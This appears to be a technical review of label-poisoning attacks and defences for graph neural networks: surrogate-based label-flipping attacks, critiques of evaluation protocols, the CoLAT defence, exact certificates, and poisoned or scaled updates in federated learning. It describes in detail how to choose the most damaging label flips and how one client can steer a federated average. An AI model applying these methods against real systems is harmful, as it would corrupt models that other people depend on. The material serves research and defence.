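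LafAK avoids retraining by attacking a surrogate model whose training problem has an exact solution. It removes σ from a two-layer GCN, which leaves Â²Xθ, where X holds the node features and θ is the product of the two weight matrices. The *diffused features* X̂ = Â²X contain no weights and need computing only once. What remains is logistic regression, which still has no exact solution, so LafAK also replaces the classification loss by squared error. With labels of +1 and −1, training becomes ridge regression:

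θ* = argmin ‖X̂_l θ − y_l‖² + λ‖θ‖² = (X̂_lᵀX̂_l + λI)⁻¹ X̂_lᵀ y_l.

X̂_l holds the diffused features of the labelled nodes, and the positive number λ keeps the weights small. The predictions for the unlabelled nodes are then

ŷ_u = X̂_u θ* = Q y_l, with Q = X̂_u (X̂_lᵀX̂_l + λI)⁻¹ X̂_lᵀ.

Q has the same role as K in label propagation. It depends on the features and the edges but not on the labels, so the two-level problem again becomes a single-level one. Unlike K, Q can have negative entries, and its rows need not sum to 1.

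Suppose that each node has one diffused feature, that four labelled nodes have the values 4, 1, −1 and −1 with the labels +1, +1, −1 and −1, and that λ = 1. Then θ* = 7/20, and the surrogate classifies every node with a positive feature as positive. Flipping the label of the node with the value 4 changes θ* to −1/20, which reverses the prediction at every node in the graph. Flipping any one of the other labels instead lowers θ* to 5/20 and changes no prediction. The most damaging label to flip is that of the node with the most extreme diffused feature, regardless of where the node is in the graph.

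LafAK chooses which labels to flip in much the same way as the probabilistic solver of Liu and colleagues (2019). On Polblogs, a network of 1,490 political blogs with 40 known party labels, Zhang's summary reports that four flips lowered accuracy by about 29%, while four random flips lowered it by 2.51% on average. The attack hardly changed accuracy on the training labels but widened the gap between training and validation accuracy. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a key reason for the damage is overfitting, in which the network fits the false labels as well as the true ones.

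### Attacking label propagation in place of the network

Liu, Huang and Yi (2022), in *Adversarial Label Poisoning Attack on Graph Neural Networks via Label Propagation*, leave the neural network out of the attack altogether. They rely on earlier work on *decoupled* GCNs, which first apply an ordinary network f_θ to each node's features and then spread the results over the graph:

Ŷ = softmax(Ā f_θ(X)),

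where Ā is a fixed propagation matrix and softmax turns scores into probabilities. That work showed that training such a model is equivalent to spreading the known labels with Ā and then training f_θ on the labels that result, with weights on the examples that change during training. An attacker who corrupts the spread labels therefore corrupts what the network learns from. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient, Direct, and Restricted Black-Box Graph Evasion Attacks*, prove a related equivalence for GCNs between two measures of how strongly one node influences another, one defined on the network and one on label propagation. They use it to fool networks that are already trained.

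The attack of Liu, Huang and Yi computes the gradient of label propagation's error with respect to each known label. It then changes the labels with the largest gradients, up to the budget, to the highest-numbered class. Two passes are usually enough. Because the method treats class numbers as quantities, its choice of flips can depend on the arbitrary order in which the classes are numbered.

Several choices of Ā worked about equally well, including the influence matrix K computed from features alone, so the attacker does not need to know the edges. Liu, Huang and Yi also report that their attack is as effective as LafAK on GCNs, but they trained every victim with its default settings. When Lingam and colleagues tuned the victim, the attack did no more damage than random flips at budgets of 5% and 15%.

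### Six pitfalls in measuring the damage

An experiment on poisoning has to simulate a defender as well as an attacker. A real defender splits the available labels into a training set and a *validation set*, and uses the validation set to choose the model's settings, called hyperparameters, and to decide when to stop training. Lingam and colleagues examined earlier tests of label poisoning and found six flaws that made the simulated defender unrealistic or the comparison unreliable.

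| Earlier practice | Why it distorts the result | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| A validation set much larger than the training set, such as 500 labels against 140 on Cora-ML | A real defender would train on most of those labels, and could not tune so precisely on a small validation set | Training and validation sets of equal size |
| No standard deviation across data splits | Accuracy depends heavily on which nodes have labels, so a gap between two attacks may be chance | Mean and standard deviation over ten splits |
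| Tests on undefended models only | Models built to tolerate false labels resist some attacks | Tests on such models too |
| The same number of labels for every class | Common classes get too few labels, which makes attacks on them look stronger | Labelled nodes drawn at random |
| Default hyperparameters | The defaults suit clean labels, and a defender would tune the model on the data at hand | A search over 20 configurations |
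| Clean validation labels | A defender who had clean labels could train on them and discard the rest | Poison all the known labels, then divide them into training and validation sets |

These corrections can weaken or strengthen an attack. Drawing labels at random weakened the optimised attacks on Cora-ML by up to 17%, and tuning weakened them further, especially at high budgets. Poisoning the validation set strengthened every attack on Cora-ML, because the defender could no longer reliably tell when the model had begun to memorise false labels.

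With all the corrections, LafAK did about 9% less damage on Cora-ML, averaged over several models. The paper's abstract gives 9% as the average discrepancy in earlier work, but in the detailed results the figure applies only to LafAK on Cora-ML. On two other citation networks, Citeseer and PubMed, LafAK sometimes looked stronger under the corrected protocol than under the default one.

The least defensible assumption was that the defender has a clean validation set. Lingam and colleagues ignored the poisoned labels and trained a GCN on 20 clean labels per class, the usual size of a training set in this field. It reached an accuracy of 85.30% on Cora-ML, 75.62% on Citeseer and 82.40% on PubMed. A defender with several hundred clean labels could therefore train on those and avoid the poisoned labels altogether.

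The corrected protocol also changes the budget, which becomes a percentage of the training and validation labels combined. Under this protocol, Cora-ML has 280 known labels, 140 for training and 140 for validation, so a 10% budget allows 28 flips, about half of them in the training set.

### Exact attacks on a surrogate, approximate attacks on the network

Lingam and colleagues then built stronger attacks of two kinds. One extends the linear surrogate to any number of classes. Let H be a matrix with a row for each labelled node, containing a 1 in the column of its class and zeros elsewhere. The surrogate's scores for the unlabelled nodes are QH, and the attacker chooses the flips that most reduce the total score of the correct classes. Changing label l from class p to class q changes that total by

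c_l = Σ_(i in q) Q_il − Σ_(i in p) Q_il,

where the sums run over the test nodes whose true class is q or p. The attacker flips the labels with the most negative values of c_l.

Each flip contributes its own c_l regardless of the others, so finding the best set requires no combinatorial search. If the attacker can also choose the wrong class, the paper uses a linear-programming solver and proves that the solution is a valid set of labels. Because the contributions add up, picking the most damaging class for each label and sorting the labels by contribution would give the same answer. However, the total score also falls when a flip lowers the score of a node that the model already misclassifies, so the exact solution to this problem may not cause the most errors.

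In one version of the attack, X̂ contains the diffused features, as in LafAK. Another uses the *neural tangent kernel* (NTK), a matrix that describes how an infinitely wide GCN would learn.

The other kind of attack uses *meta-learning* and works on the victim's actual network. It trains the network for 15 steps, differentiates back through those steps to find how changing each label would affect the test loss, adjusts which labels it flips, and repeats. On average it did less damage than attacks using a linear stand-in, although it should be more faithful to the victim's network. One reason, according to Lingam and colleagues, is that the linear problem can be solved exactly, whereas the meta-learning search runs into optimisation difficulties.

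The evaluation protocol affected this comparison too. On Cora-ML with a budget of 5%, the earlier protocol left the victim with 61.8% accuracy under meta-learning and 66.8% under the two-class linear surrogate. Under the corrected protocol the order was reversed, at 79.8% and 76.6%. The table gives the victim's accuracy on Cora-ML under the corrected protocol:

| Attack | Attacker knows the edges | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
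|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear surrogate, two classes | yes | 76.6% | 69.5% | 55.6% | 47.5% |
| Linear surrogate, two classes | no | 78.0% | 74.8% | 63.2% | 50.4% |
| LafAK | yes | 76.4% | 74.0% | 63.5% | 52.8% |
| LafAK | no | 77.5% | 75.6% | 65.5% | 53.9% |
| Meta-learning | yes | 79.8% | 73.4% | 61.6% | 54.5% |

LafAK was as strong as the new attack with a 5% budget but weaker with larger budgets. The paper reports the largest gain over earlier attacks as about 8% in its abstract and about 13% in its results.

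Meta-learning has had more success with edges, the focus of most research on GNN robustness. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) uses it to choose which edges to add or remove before training, without changing any labels. A linear surrogate helps less here because the attacker can no longer score each change once and sort the scores. Changing an edge alters Â and therefore Q, and two changes near each other interact because the diffused features contain the square of Â. Edge poisoning also requires different access. Someone who labels documents for a company can submit false labels but may be unable to change the citations between the documents.

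### Why flips between two classes can do more harm

LafAK originally handled only two classes, so on data with more classes it flipped labels only between the two most frequent ones. In tests by Lingam and colleagues, attacks restricted in this way usually did more damage than unrestricted ones. They had expected the restriction to weaken an attack, since an unrestricted attacker could always choose the same flips.

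The paper proves, using an approximate formula for accuracy, that random flips do the most harm when the false labels of a class all go to one other class. Spreading them over more classes means that more labels must be flipped before any wrong label is as common as the true one. If each label of a class is flipped with probability ε and the false labels are spread evenly over s other classes, the true label keeps a share of 1 − ε and each wrong label gets ε/s. These shares are equal when ε = s/(s + 1), which is half of the labels with one wrong class and 86% with the six wrong classes of Cora-ML.

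The proof does not cover optimised flips. Two experiments suggest that unrestricted attacks fit the surrogate too closely. When the victim trained with the usual classification loss instead of the surrogate's squared error, its accuracy under the unrestricted attack was 1.8 points higher at a budget of 5% and 9.9 points higher at 30%. Under the two-class attack, accuracy changed by at most 2.2 points in either direction. In the second experiment, with 15% of labels poisoned, the unrestricted attack was stronger against an untuned GCN, which scored 59.1% under it and 65.5% under the two-class attack. Once the defender tuned the model, the two-class attack was stronger.

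Two-class flips therefore have an advantage only because current search methods are weak. An attacker who could solve the full problem against the real network would do at least as well without the restriction to two classes.

### How much accuracy an undefended network loses

Bissessur, Bal and Muehlebach (2026), in *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning*, propose a defence called CoLAT and, for comparison, measure what happens to a GCN without one. They use the data splits of Lingam and colleagues for the three citation networks and two of their attacks: the NTK attack, restricted to two classes, and SMulti, which may use all of them. The accuracy of the undefended network was as follows:

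| Data set | Clean | NTK 5% | NTK 10% | NTK 30% | SMulti 5% | SMulti 10% | SMulti 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 82.7% | 76.8% | 64.7% | 46.3% | 75.9% | 66.7% | 35.6% |
| Citeseer | 74.1% | 74.0% | 67.2% | 33.2% | 68.4% | 67.4% | 41.0% |
| PubMed | 79.4% | 73.5% | 69.4% | 35.2% | 74.8% | 74.3% | 49.9% |
| OGBN-ArXiv | 70.9% | 70.0% | 68.4% | 47.4% | 68.0% | 64.4% | 20.7% |
| Amazon-ratings | 44.1% | 43.4% | 42.2% | 32.1% | 41.1% | 37.4% | 16.6% |

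The NTK attack lowered accuracy on Cora-ML by 18 percentage points when it poisoned 10% of the labels and by 36 points when it poisoned 30%. The decline is not always steady. On Citeseer, the same attack had almost no effect at 5%, lowered accuracy by 7 points at 10%, and cut it to 36.8%, half the original level, at 20%.

SMulti did more damage than the two-class attack on Cora-ML at 30% and in every comparison on the last two data sets, so two-class flips are not always stronger. SMulti may have done better in these cases because Bissessur and colleagues chose each method's hyperparameters once and kept them for all experiments. Lingam and colleagues had found unrestricted attacks strongest against models that were not tuned on the poisoned labels.

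OGBN-ArXiv, with 169,343 papers, was too large for either attack to run in full. Bissessur and colleagues approximated theirs by splitting the graph into pieces, attacking each one separately and combining the flips. This did less damage than the earlier attack by Lingam and colleagues, who used their two-class linear surrogate on the whole graph. With a budget of 5%, they brought accuracy down to 48.2%, while random flips left it at 66.9%. The two papers trained different networks, so their figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is too wide to treat the result of Bissessur and colleagues as evidence that large graphs are more robust. The number of flips an attacker needs does protect a large graph. Five per cent of the training labels in OGBN-ArXiv is more than 4,500, compared with 14 flips among all the known labels of Cora-ML.

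Amazon-ratings has low *homophily*, the tendency of connected nodes to share a label. So does Actor, a network of actors linked by co-occurrence. Actor has five classes, and a clean GCN reaches only 29.4% accuracy on it. The NTK attack lowered that accuracy by less than 5 points at a budget of 20%. SMulti lowered it to 20.0% at a budget of 10% and to 10.8% at 30%, which is worse than guessing. These losses are smaller in points than those on Cora-ML because a GCN gains little from edges between nodes with different labels, so it has less accuracy to lose. As a share of the original accuracy, however, SMulti's reduction at 30% was larger on Actor (63%) than on Cora-ML (57%).

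GNNs are thus fragile when an attacker chooses a tenth or more of the labels, at least on the citation networks used in most tests. Lingam and colleagues think smaller budgets are more likely in practice, and their effect depends on the graph and the attack. With a budget of 5% on Coauthor-Physics, a network of researchers, the NTK attack did not measurably reduce the accuracy of the undefended GCN that Bissessur and colleagues tested, but SMulti reduced it by 15 points. Poisoning is also hard to notice from the graph. In Cora-ML, poisoning 30% of the labels lowered the share of edges between nodes with the same label only from 82% to 77%.

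### What the attacker has to know

Most of these figures assume that the attacker knows the true labels of the test nodes, which the victim does not have. As with label propagation, this assumption matters little. When Lingam and colleagues gave the attacker a model's predictions for those nodes instead, the attack using the linear surrogate did almost the same damage and still beat earlier attacks that used the true labels. LafAK also lost very little effectiveness in the same test, according to Zhang's summary. Liu, Huang and Yi found that their method was more effective and more stable with predicted labels than with true ones.

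All three groups tested this on graphs where a clean model is usually right. On a graph like Actor, about 70% of the clean model's predictions would be wrong, so an attack meant to move the victim away from those predictions could correct some of its errors.

Keeping the victim's architecture secret gives little protection. LafAK computes its flips on a linearised GCN, yet with 30% of the Cora-ML labels poisoned, Bissessur and colleagues measured 52.0% for a GCN, 53.0% for a graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, and 58.0% for GraphSAGE, which samples neighbours at random. Hiding the edges helps somewhat more. An attacker who instead linked each node to its 20 most similar nodes did 1 to 8 points less damage with the linear surrogate. But all of these attackers knew every node's features and the known labels, and none of the surrogates could be computed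 without the features.

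## Defending graph labels and proving limits on the damage

The simplest defence against false labels is to check them by hand before training. Checking a label takes about as much work as assigning it did, so engineers with many labels need to decide which to check first. Franci and colleagues propose starting with the labels that have the largest influence range, the score their attack uses to select targets.

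To test this, they flipped the 10% of known labels with the highest scores and then spent a fixed effort on repair. One repair corrected the top third of the flipped labels. The other labelled the same number of new points. With a quarter of the points labelled, the error rates of label propagation were as follows:

| Data | Clean | After the attack | New points labelled | Influential labels rechecked |
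|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.58% | 29.94% | 27.21% | 17.12% |
| CIFAR-10 | 17.34% | 35.67% | 34.78% | 23.75% |
| RCV1 | 6.91% | 33.18% | 31.07% | 20.31% |

Rechecking removed 44% of the added error on MNIST, 49% on RCV1 and 65% on CIFAR-10, so the paper's claim that rechecking halves the effect is fair on average. New labels removed less than 10% of the added error.

However, the test favours the defence. The score depends on the features, not the labels, so the engineers ranked the points exactly as the attacker did, and every label they rechecked was false. On MNIST they checked about 108 labels and corrected all of them, whereas checking the same number at random would have found about 11 false labels. Franci and colleagues did not test the defence against flips chosen by any other method. An attacker who expects the check can also leave the top-ranked labels alone and flip the next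 ones, although these influence fewer points and so do less damage.

### Random errors and chosen ones

Most automatic defences for GNNs come from research on label noise, where labels are wrong at random. Bissessur and colleagues argue that these methods transfer poorly to poisoning, because an attacker chooses which labels to flip to suit the data. One common method from that research is to treat the labels with the smallest training loss as reliable, since a network usually fits true labels more easily than scattered false ones.

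The four-node example used earlier to explain LafAK, in which each node's true label is the sign of its diffused feature, shows how this rule can fail. After the linear surrogate has trained on one false label, its squared errors on the labels it was given are:

| Feature of the node | Error if the false label is on node 1 | Error if the false label is on node 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | **0.64** |
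| 1 | **1.56** | 1.10 |
| −1 (both nodes) | 0.56 | 1.10 |

Here "node 1" and "node 4" are the nodes with those features, and bold type marks the false label. The rule detects the false label on the ordinary node, where it has the largest error. But on the extreme node, which an attacker would choose, the false label has the smallest error because it has shifted the whole model towards it, so the rule would treat it as more reliable than the three true labels.

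Bissessur and colleagues tested three label-noise methods on poisoned graphs. RTGNN uses the small-loss rule, corrects labels and adds edges between similar nodes. CRGNN trains the network to give a node similar representations when some of its features or edges are hidden. PIGNN estimates which pairs of nodes share a class, on the grounds that these estimates are more reliable than single labels. With SMulti poisoning 10% of the labels on Cora-ML, an undefended GCN reached 66.7% accuracy, compared with 57.4% for RTGNN, 62.1% for CRGNN and 74.5% for PIGNN. CP, the defence published with LafAK, trains the network to predict each node's community in the graph as well as its label, and reached 69.7%.

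These results are more mixed than the argument suggests. RTGNN scored only 63.0% on Cora-ML even with clean labels, so poisoning does not explain much of its deficit there. On Coauthor-Physics, RTGNN reached 92.5% when the NTK attack poisoned 10% of the labels, while the undefended network fell to 65.8%. Noise methods are unreliable against label flips chosen by an attacker, but they sometimes work very well. Bissessur and colleagues ran these tests to promote a rival method, so an independent comparison would carry more weight.

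### CoLAT: training on labels that keep changing

Their own defence, CoLAT, deliberately adds false labels during training. It uses two networks, a classifier and a detector, and repeats four steps:

1. The classifier takes a training step on the current labels, including any false ones.
2. The detector computes a vector z_i of length 1 for each node and takes a training step that makes these vectors similar for neighbours with the same label and dissimilar for neighbours with different labels.
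3. Each labelled node receives a score for how badly its label fits its neighbourhood.
4. The k nodes with the highest scores receive new labels. Each gets the label, other than its current one, on which the classifier's loss is greatest.

The score is the average of a penalty over the node's edges. For an edge between i and j, the penalty is

1 − z_i·z_j if the labels are the same, and max(0, z_i·z_j − γ) if they differ,

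where γ is a threshold between 0 and 1. Suppose that γ is 0.5 and that a node's vector has a product of 0.9 with each neighbour's, because their features and surroundings are alike. If all the labels agree, the node scores 0.1. If its own label is false, it scores 0.4. The formula needs a label at both ends of an edge, although only 140 of the 2,810 nodes in Cora-ML are in the training set, and the description leaves open how the method treats the other edges.

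Step 4 seems counterintuitive because it replaces a suspicious label with the one the classifier rates least likely. Changing a false label always restores the true one when there are two classes, but often does not when there are seven. In one run on Cora-ML, SMulti had falsified 28 labels. CoLAT restored 10 of them, changed 7 to other wrong classes and falsified 13 that had been correct. This raised the number of false labels from 28 to 31, but test accuracy improved by 12 points. In another run, under the NTK attack, CoLAT corrected no poisoned labels and accuracy still improved by 10 points.

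Most of the benefit must therefore come from something other than cleaning the data. A plausible explanation is that the suspicious labels change too often for the classifier to memorise them, which would counter the overfitting that Zhang and colleagues saw under LafAK. Two further experiments fit this explanation. When the detector changed labels only once, before training, accuracy under SMulti at 20% rose by about 8 points instead of 26. The choice of nodes also matters. When CoLAT relabelled the nodes that agreed best with their neighbours, accuracy under the NTK attack at 10% was 57.4%, worse than the 64.7% of an undefended GCN.

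### How much CoLAT recovers

CoLAT's largest gains came against heavy poisoning of graphs with high homophily:

| Data and attack | Undefended | PIGNN | CoLAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML, NTK 10% | 64.7% | 67.3% | 77.7% |
| Cora-ML, SMulti 30% | 35.6% | 48.9% | 67.4% |
| Citeseer, NTK 20% | 36.8% | 38.2% | 66.7% |
| Citeseer, SMulti 5% | 68.4% | 73.3% | 71.0% |
| Citeseer, SMulti 20% | 61.7% | 69.8% | 62.0% |
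| PubMed, NTK 30% | 35.2% | 45.7% | 76.4% |
| PubMed, SMulti 10% | 74.3% | 79.8% | 78.4% |

PIGNN did better than CoLAT in two Citeseer settings and one PubMed setting, and on Citeseer with SMulti at 20%, CoLAT was barely better than no defence. On the two Coauthor networks, the paper's table shows CoLAT doing worse than another defence in four configurations, one of them by only 0.01 percentage points, although the text says this happened in just one.

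CoLAT trains quickly. On Coauthor-Physics, it took 7.7 seconds, compared with 4.2 seconds for an undefended GCN and 859 seconds for RTGNN. It also runs on OGBN-ArXiv, where it raised accuracy from 47.4% to 61.8% under the NTK attack at 30%, but only from 20.7% to 24.9% under SMulti.

The method depends on homophily. In Actor, where only 22% of edges join nodes with the same label, nodes normally disagree with their neighbours, so disagreement is weak evidence that a label is false. CoLAT lowered accuracy there from 29.4% to 27.8% on clean labels and made little difference under the NTK attack. Under SMulti, it raised accuracy from 20.0% to 24.4% at a budget of 10% and from 10.8% to 14.4% at 30%, but 14.4% is still worse than guessing. CoLAT did worse on Amazon-ratings, where it lowered accuracy by 5 points on clean labels and from 16.6% to 14.1% under SMulti at 30%.

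Bissessur and colleagues acknowledge that they tested CoLAT only against attacks computed without regard to it, and that an attacker who knows about it might exploit its assumptions. Such an attacker could, for example, flip the labels of linked nodes to the same false class, so that the labels agree and the nodes' scores stay low. A full attack of this kind remains possible, but the paper argues that it would require a great deal of computation, because the attacker would have to anticipate both the detector and the changing labels.

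### A certificate for one prediction

Only a proof can cover attacks that nobody has tried, and a certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change a prediction. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) derives the first exact certificate for neural networks against label flips. An exact certificate either proves that no permitted set of flips changes the prediction or produces a set that does.

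The derivation rests on a property of very wide networks. Let N_ti be the neural tangent kernel for nodes t and i, which measures how similarly the network's outputs at the two nodes respond to changes in its parameters. Suppose that training minimises the soft-margin loss, max(0, 1 − y_i f_i), where f_i is the output at labelled node i, plus a penalty on the weights of the last layer. In the limit of infinite width, the trained network makes the same predictions as a *support vector machine* (SVM), an older kind of classifier, with N as its kernel. The SVM classifies node t by the sign of

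p_t = Σ_i α_i y_i N_ti.

This is again a weighted sum of the known labels, but the weights now depend on the labels through α_i. Training sets each α_i according to the margin y_i p_i. α_i is 0 if the margin is above 1, a constant C if it is below 1, and anywhere from 0 to C if it is exactly 1.

When C is very small, every margin stays below 1, so every α_i equals C whatever the labels are. The weights are then fixed, as in label propagation, and certifying one node is easy. Suppose four positive labels have weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in a prediction, giving a score of 1. The worst single flip, of the label with weight 0.4, lowers the score to 0.2, so the prediction is certified against any single flip. Also flipping the label with weight 0.3 lowers the score to −0.4, so the prediction is not certified against two flips.

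With a larger C, flipping one label can change α for all the others, so sorting the weights no longer finds the worst set of labels to flip. Sabanayagam and colleagues turn the search into a problem that standard software can solve exactly. The rule relating α_i to the margin holds exactly when the SVM has finished training, so they can replace the inner training problem with this rule, which reduces the two-level problem to a single level.

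The remaining difficulty is that the rule contains products of unknowns, such as z_i = α_i ỹ_i, where ỹ_i is the label after the attack. Because ỹ_i can only be +1 or −1, this product is equivalent to the linear inequalities

−α_i ≤ z_i ≤ α_i and α_i − C(1 − ỹ_i) ≤ z_i ≤ C(1 + ỹ_i) − α_i.

If ỹ_i is +1, they force z_i to equal α_i, and if it is −1, they force z_i to equal −α_i. The either-or conditions on the margins become linear too, with the help of variables that can only be 0 or 1. What results is a *mixed-integer linear program*, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The solver then looks for the flips that

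minimise s Σ_i z_i N_ti within the budget,

where s is the sign of the clean prediction. If the minimum is positive, no permitted set of flips can change the prediction. Otherwise the solution contains the flips that do, with a score of exactly zero counted as a change. No step involves an approximation.

### Certifying the whole test set at once

Certifying nodes one at a time can overstate the damage a single attack can do. An attacker might be able to change each of two predictions, but only by flipping a different label for each. With a budget of one flip, neither prediction can be certified alone, yet any single attack leaves at least one of them unchanged. Since a model usually trains once and then classifies everything, the number of predictions that one attack can change is a more useful measure of the damage. Sabanayagam and colleagues therefore also derive a *collective* certificate,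 which adds a yes-or-no variable for each test node and finds the single set of flips that changes the most predictions.

The main experiments used two-class graphs, including the two largest classes of Cora-ML, with ten labelled nodes per class. On Cora-ML, with four of the 20 labels flipped, the one-node certificate could not guarantee any prediction by any GNN. The collective certificate guaranteed that between 38% and 46% of the predictions would not change, depending on the GNN.

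A single flipped label can do great damage. On the Karate Club network, a small record of friendships among club members, the certificate identified one label whose falsification lowers a GCN's accuracy by 50%. On Citeseer with all six classes and 120 labels, a GCN classified 66% of nodes correctly, but the one-node certificate guaranteed correct predictions against one flip for only 10.7%. For most of the correctly classified nodes, therefore, some single flip could change the prediction, though not the same flip for every node.

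### Which networks resist best

Exact certificates let researchers compare architectures without relying on a particular attack, which might suit one of them. Sabanayagam and colleagues applied the one-node certificate to two-class Cora-ML with one flipped label. They certified correct predictions for 79.1% of nodes with APPNP, which spreads the network's scores over the graph in a way similar to PageRank. The figure was 52.8% for GraphSAGE and 22.7% for a plain network that ignores the edges.

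No architecture was the most robust on every dataset. A GCN with skip connections, which carry the output of an early layer past later ones, did best on two-class Citeseer. SGC, a GCN without the step that replaces negative numbers with zero, did best on synthetic graphs. With three of 20 labels flipped on those graphs, the collective certificate guaranteed that 82.3% of SGC's predictions would survive, compared with 48.0% of the GCN's. Many other gaps were too small to establish a ranking. With two labels flipped on Cora-ML, the figures were 63.2% for SGC and 62.4% for APPNP, but both varied by about 10 points depending on which nodes had labels.

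The comparison with the plain network is relevant to a common explanation for the fragility of GNNs, also given by Bissessur and colleagues, that passing information along edges spreads the effect of false labels. At small budgets, the plain network, which ignores the edges, was nearly always the least robust. Denser graphs and higher homophily also made GNNs more robust, presumably because true labels spread along the edges too. The comparison between the plain network and GNNs reversed at large budgets. With half the labels flipped on Cora-ML, 17.2% of the plain network's predictions were certain to survive, compared with 8.4% of the GCN's.

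### A plateau at intermediate budgets

The collective certificate also revealed a pattern that attacks had not. For a GCN on two-class graphs, the share of predictions certain to survive was as follows:

| Labels flipped | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 86.4% | 55.6% | 46.8% | 43.6% | 43.6% | 41.6% | 8.4% |
| Polblogs | 73.2% | 42.4% | 42.0% | 42.0% | 42.0% | 42.0% | 4.4% |
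| Citeseer | 65.6% | 50.0% | 41.6% | 35.6% | 29.2% | 21.6% | 6.8% |

On Polblogs, an attacker with six label flips could do no more harm than one with three. Sabanayagam and colleagues do not identify the cause, but the graph cannot be the whole explanation, because the plain network showed a similar plateau on synthetic data.

One possible cause is that an attack that pushes every prediction into one class can't change the nodes the clean model already assigned to that class. With two classes of similar size, these nodes make up a little under half of the total. Changing them as well would require pushing predictions in both directions at once, which might take many more flips. This would fit the values near 42% on Cora-ML and Polblogs, but not the steady decline on Citeseer.

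### Where the guarantee stops

The certificate is exact only for infinitely wide networks trained with the soft-margin loss. For a network whose narrowest layer has w units, the output differs from the SVM's by an amount of order (ln w)/√w, with a probability that approaches 1 as w grows. Sabanayagam and colleagues note that the constants in such bounds are unknown, so nobody can yet calculate the probability for a particular network. The GCNs in most of the CoLAT tests had 16 hidden units and were trained with a different loss, so the guarantee does not apply to them.

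Computing time also limits these certificates. The program for one node in a two-class problem has three yes-or-no variables per label, and the solving time can grow exponentially with the number of variables. One node took seconds to minutes, while the collective certificate for 50 test nodes took 4.2 hours on average and in rare cases three days. The exact certificate was too slow to compute for all seven classes of Cora-ML. A relaxed version, which lets the attacker choose separate flips against each class, took about 20 minutes per node. It can fail to certify a robust prediction but never certifies a vulnerable one, and on Citeseer it agreed almost perfectly with the exact version. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) reports a label certificate that scales to OGBN-ArXiv, which would remove much of this limit.

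The guarantee also covers only labels. Changing a feature or an edge changes N, which the program treats as fixed. An earlier certificate for poisoned features uses the same equivalence with an SVM, but it is not exact because it involves products of two continuous variables, which no set of linear inequalities can reproduce. Label checks also miss poisoning that leaves the labels correct. *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Ma and Dai, 2026) describes a backdoor attack that attaches triggers to correctly labelled nodes, so there is no false label to find.

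### Guarantees from many models

Two older approaches certify a vote among many models instead of analysing training. *Randomised smoothing* trains models on copies of the labels with random flips and predicts the class they choose most often. If that class wins by a wide enough margin, a few more flips by an attacker cannot change the result. *Partition-based* methods divide the training set into separate parts and train one model on each, so a false label affects only one model and changes at most one vote. If 100 models vote 70 to 30, an attacker who flips 19 labels can at most reduce the result to 51 to 49, which leaves the prediction unchanged.

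Neither argument depends on the width of the networks. However, the guarantee applies to the vote, not to a single network trained on all the labels. It is also incomplete, because a prediction whose margin is too small to certify may still be safe. The 20 flips that could overturn the vote in theory may not change the 20 models' votes. Sabanayagam and colleagues therefore consider these methods unsuitable for comparing architectures, since a lower certified figure may reflect a looser bound instead of a weaker network.

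Scarce labels make partitioning harder. Dividing the 140 training labels of Cora-ML among 20 models would leave each with seven, or one per class on average. Partitioning has also given weak guarantees against poisoned edges. According to *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, these guarantees fall below the accuracy of a plain network, which ignores edges and is therefore immune to changes in them. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) combines the exact and partition-based approaches by applying exact certification to the ensembles.

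## What a malicious client can change

Flipping a label in a graph moves each prediction by only twice the label's weight in the influence matrix K. A federated client that can choose the numbers it sends to the server has no such limit on its effect. If it can choose only its training data, the limit depends on the type of model and which inputs the system accepts.

### Poisoned data, manipulated updates and Byzantine clients

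A client that poisons only its data still follows the training procedure, whereas a model poisoner manipulates the update. Zhang and colleagues distinguish manipulation during training, such as changing the learning rate, from manipulation of the finished update, such as reversing its sign. Some attackers also observe honest clients' updates before choosing their own. A *Byzantine* client may send anything, through malice or failure. The term describes a worst-case assumption rather than a method of attack, and comes from research on faults in distributed computing.

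The survey *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) points out that model poisoning is at least as powerful as data poisoning, because a model poisoner can always train on poisoned data and send the result. A Byzantine client can do anything a model poisoner can. A defence that provably withstands ten Byzantine clients therefore also withstands ten clients with poisoned data, but a defence tested only against poisoned data may fail against manipulated updates.

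Some cases are hard to classify without knowing exactly what went wrong:

| Case | What is wrong | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital's software assigns the wrong diagnosis code to one disease | the data | accidental error |
| A hospital employee falsifies the same codes | the data | data poisoning |
| A compromised phone application feeds false text to intact training software | the data | data poisoning |
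| A compromised phone application alters the training software or its output | the update | model poisoning |
| A faulty sensor records wrong temperatures | the data | accidental error |
| Faulty memory scrambles the numbers that a device sends | the update | Byzantine failure |

The server receives the same update from the hospital whether the wrong codes are a mistake or sabotage, because the same software trains on the same records. Checking the computation would not reveal sabotage. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) point out in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* that a data poisoner can hand over its entire data set and prove that it carried out every step correctly. Where there is no agreed truth, as in content moderation, the poisoner can also claim that its labels are sincere.

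The application on the phone can carry out the model poisoning in the fourth row only if it can access the training software. A safeguard that guarantees intact software would stop that attack but not the data poisoning in the third row. The sensor is a Byzantine client only in the broad sense that a Byzantine guarantee covers it. Its errors are not malicious, but a reading far outside the normal range can still produce an unusually large update.

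### The arithmetic of one client in a hundred

Suppose 100 clients have equal weight. A client that sends the update d contributes d/100 to the average, so to move the average by v, it sends 100v. If it can also estimate the other updates, it can set the average to any value. For example, suppose 99 honest clients each send +0.01 for one parameter, and the attacker wants an average of −0.05. The honest updates add up to 0.99, so the attacker sends −5.99, which makes the total −5 and the average −0.05. Model-replacement attacks use the same multiplication to install a complete backdoored model.

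The attacker's update in this example is about 600 times as large as an honest one. A server that inspects updates could easily detect it, but plain averaging doesn't include this check.

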